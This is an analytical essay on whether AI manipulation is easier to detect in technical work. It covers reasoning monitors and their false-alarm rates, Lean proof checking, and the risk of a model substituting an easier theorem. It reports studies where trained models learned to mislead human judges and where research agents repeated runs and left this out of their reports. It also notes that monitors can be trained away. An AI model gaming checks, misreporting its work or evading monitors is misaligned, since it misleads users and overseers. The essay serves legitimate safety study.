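Suppose a monitor reads an AI system's reasoning and flags every run in which the system thinks about how its reader will react. The table uses invented rates for 10,000 runs in each field, 100 of them manipulative.

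| | Physics | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest runs that the monitor flags | 1% (99 of 9,900) | 70% (6,930 of 9,900) |
| Manipulative runs that the monitor flags | 80% (80 of 100) | 90% (90 of 100) |
| Total flags | 179 | 7,020 |
| Chance that a flagged run is manipulative | 45% | 1.3% |

The monitor misses twice as many manipulative runs in physics as in advice, but it is far more useful in physics because nearly half of the 179 runs it flags are manipulative. In advice, a reviewer would have to read 7,020 flagged conversations to find 90 manipulative ones. Even then, the reviewer might not be able to tell which ones are manipulative, because an honest adviser also thinks about the client's reactions.

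More conversations can make up for weak flags, just as a long run of recommendations can expose a biased pension adviser. If an adviser is either always honest or always manipulative, and the flags are independent, about 18 flagged conversations in a row raise suspicion as much as one flag does in physics.

Manipulation is easier to detect in physics almost entirely because honest runs rarely set off the monitor. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 1%, a flagged run would have only a 7.5% chance of being manipulative. This could easily happen if the system had to explain its results as well as calculate them, because a good explainer thinks about what the reader already knows and where she might get lost. The false alarm rate measured on calculations would then be a poor estimate of the rate on explanations.

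The calculation also assumes that the monitor can read a manipulative system's reasoning. If the monitor caught only 8% of manipulative physics runs, a flagged run would again have about a 7.5% chance of being manipulative, and the monitor would miss 92 of the 100 manipulative runs. Developers could cause this low detection rate by training a system until the monitor stopped flagging it.

In the case of Claude Mythos Preview and the forbidden macro, the model's internal activity seemed to concern a grader, which gives some support to the idea that thoughts about people stand out in technical work. But a model in training usually has a grader, so it may often think about one during honest work. Researchers would need to know how often that happens to estimate how useful the monitor is.

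### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics now has a nearly ideal check. People can write proofs in the programming language Lean, which *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes as having a small trusted core, called the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel tests whether a proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. It applies the same rules whether the author is a careful mathematician or an AI system trained to deceive, and the eloquence of the proof doesn't affect the result.

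AI systems already produce such proofs for serious problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten results on 1 August about problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. Each came with a Lean proof that a machine can recheck, and the computing for all ten cost about $2,000. The approach works for software too. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the data compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

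The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. The reference manual for Lean explains that a successful check is meaningful only if the statement does match, and if the people who wrote any imported libraries were honest. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that it works. The system writes the statement to prove as "the output is in increasing order". A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean will accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, warns that a machine can certify the wrong theorem because of errors in this translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean.

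Users can reduce the risk by writing the statement themselves. The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for users who have reason to distrust a proof's author. The user writes the statement in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves that exact statement. This stops an AI system from substituting an easier theorem without the user noticing.

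Formal proof checking doesn't help a user who can't tell whether her own statement is right, or who lets the system write the statement and explain why it is suitable. She then has to judge an explanation again, though she usually has much less to judge. OpenAI's ten results fill 249 pages, but someone who wants to know what they establish can concentrate on the statements and definitions and let the proof checker's kernel verify the arguments.

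### Learning to pass a weaker check

Most technical work has no check as strong as Lean. Two experiments from 2024 show what can happen when developers train a model using a weaker check. The models are far out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the incentives remain.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. For reading, the reward came from a second model that had learned to imitate human judgments. There weren't enough human judgments to do the same for programming. The researchers had noticed that students checking a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two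 simplest tests for each problem.

They then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

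| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. If half of all programs were correct and students always accepted those, the chance that an accepted program was correct would have fallen from 77% before training to 68% afterwards.

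The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer separate, clearly named parts and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that students look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test, so the student caught it.

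The programming problems did have a good independent check, an average of 34 tests each, which the researchers used to identify incorrect programs. But the reward was not based on the full set, and the students did not use it either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often. A technical task therefore protects against manipulation only if someone uses the strong check, preferably during training.

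The programming result is harder to reconcile with the idea that manipulators can be detected by their reasoning about people. The model's reward came from tests, so it had no need to think about a reader. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and students who relied on similar tests accepted them. A monitor looking for reasoning about people might have found none. Many philosophers wouldn't call this manipulation, because the model may have had no aim concerning the students, but the students still ended up with false beliefs.

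Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Such a probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a particular trigger. It did little better than guessing on the model trained with simple tests. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

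In the other 2024 experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues asked for convincing errors. They had a large OpenAI model write solutions to school mathematics problems while a much smaller model, the verifier, judged them. Half the time, they told the large model to be "helpful" and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The other half, they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the large model against it.

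Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones might have a single slip, such as turning one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People checking solutions under time pressure were also worse at spotting the errors in later ones, though this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. If the result holds, the model learned to fool people by training against a small AI judge.

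The verifiers also improved. One trained with about a hundredth of the large model's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried after the first round, while one trained with about a thousandth still had weaknesses until the fourth. But a verifier as large as the model it judged did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it. Kumar and Garrabrant had a similar worry about AI systems that can predict the engineers who check their work.

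Helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and people could check them faster and more reliably. But the most accurate model was one that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people found them harder to judge. An independent check on the answer removes the reward for misleading readers, but also any reward for explaining the answer to them. Rewarding explanation as well brings back the incentive to manipulate that Armstrong warned about.

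The problem persisted in 2026, when the model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to get its AI judge to accept wrong solutions, though no one had asked it to.

### Research reports that leave things out

AI research has some of the advantages of mathematics, because experiments produce scores that others can check. But researchers also write up their work, and they choose what to mention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that covered both the scores and the write-up. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. The researchers compared the models' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

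Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after the researchers adjusted for the extra time it took and excluded gains outside the task. Fable's method produced no improvement. Both models still submitted reports implying they had succeeded.

Part of the apparent success came from repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so a model that reports its best run can make a useless method look good. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Transcripts show that both models recognised this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and for only some of the measurements, while Sol left its repeats out of its report entirely.

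This resembles the private experiments in Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's model of persuasion. The write-ups were also misleading because they described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue. Someone who checked them sentence by sentence could have found little to correct.

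A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised in training. It didn't mention the method or say its work was based on anything earlier. But it had searched its starting code for the method's abbreviation, which gave the researchers evidence that it knew the method.

In one respect, this supports the claim that misleading work is easier to detect in technical tasks. The researchers could compare scores, allow for training time and see which runs the models had repeated. Someone who has just received one-sided advice about a divorce can't make similar checks. But the researchers had to check every result themselves, and Owen and Bye point out that this undercuts the value of handing research to an AI system.

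The clues also differed from those in the physics example. The models revealed what they were doing through their remarks about scores, so a monitor looking for thoughts about readers might have missed it. A monitor that flagged every thought about raising the score would flag many honest runs, since the models' task was to raise it. A better monitor would have to distinguish improving a method from exploiting chance, which requires some knowledge of statistics but perhaps not of psychology.

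It is unclear whether the models manipulated anyone. Owen and Bye can't say how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating, how much was confusion and how much was incoherence. If manipulation depends on the speaker's aims, there is therefore no way to tell whether the reports were manipulative, although they were misleading whichever explanation is right.

Checking is also much easier when the reviewer already knows a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. They were well placed to judge because they had already answered the same questions. Reviewers don't have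 that advantage when nobody has answered the question yet.

### A technical task still leaves the human model in place

Three things might keep an AI system from manipulating people. The system might contain no model of humans, its task might not need one, or humans might not judge its work. The table shows how some of these can be true when others aren't.

| System | Does it contain a human model? | Does its task need one? | What judges its work? |
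|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that learned Go only by playing itself | No | No | The rules of the game |
| A language model proving a theorem that a person stated in Lean | Yes | No | The kernel |
| The programming model of Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | Two simple tests in training, then students |
| The sneaky model of Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | No | A smaller AI in training, then people |
| The research agents that Owen and Bye describe | Yes | Only for the write-up | Scores, then researchers |
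| A pension adviser built on a language model | Yes | Yes | The client |

Only the Go player has no model of people. The others learned about people from human writing, and they may use that knowledge even in technical work, because influencing people may make a task easier to finish even when the task doesn't require it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the model that tried to persuade a real person during a technical challenge had not been instructed to do so.

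Whether a task requires thinking about people matters mainly for monitoring. If the model can do the task honestly without such thoughts, their presence can be a sign of manipulation, even if the model knows a lot about people. This is the strongest reason to expect manipulation by current models to be easier to detect in technical tasks, and it applies without removing anything from the model. But the task has to stay narrow, since a model that runs a whole laboratory has honest reasons to think about people.

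Replacing human judges removes the reward for convincing people, but the replacement may be no harder to fool. An AI judge may have weaknesses too, including some that people share. The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment could not be persuaded, but training against them still produced programs that misled students. A replacement has to test whether the work is right, even after the system has had a lot of practice at passing.

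*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some results from research on methods such as debate might carry over if a purely algorithmic, independent system replaced the human feedback. Lean can provide that feedback for theorems and for software whose purpose people can state exactly. For a bridge or a drug, a machine can check some of the calculations, but people still have to decide whether they describe the real bridge or patient.

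Developers could take more advantage of these differences by dividing the work between two AI systems. One could produce a proof or a design without writing anything for a human reader, and an independent check could accept or reject it. The monitor would most plausibly have a low rate of false alarms there. The second system could then explain the result. Even when honest, it would reason a lot about the reader, so the monitor would be nearly as weak as it is for personal advice. But the explainer would have less room to mislead, because readers could compare its explanation with an answer that had already passed the check. They would still depend on the explainer to tell them which assumptions mattered and what the result meant for their decision.
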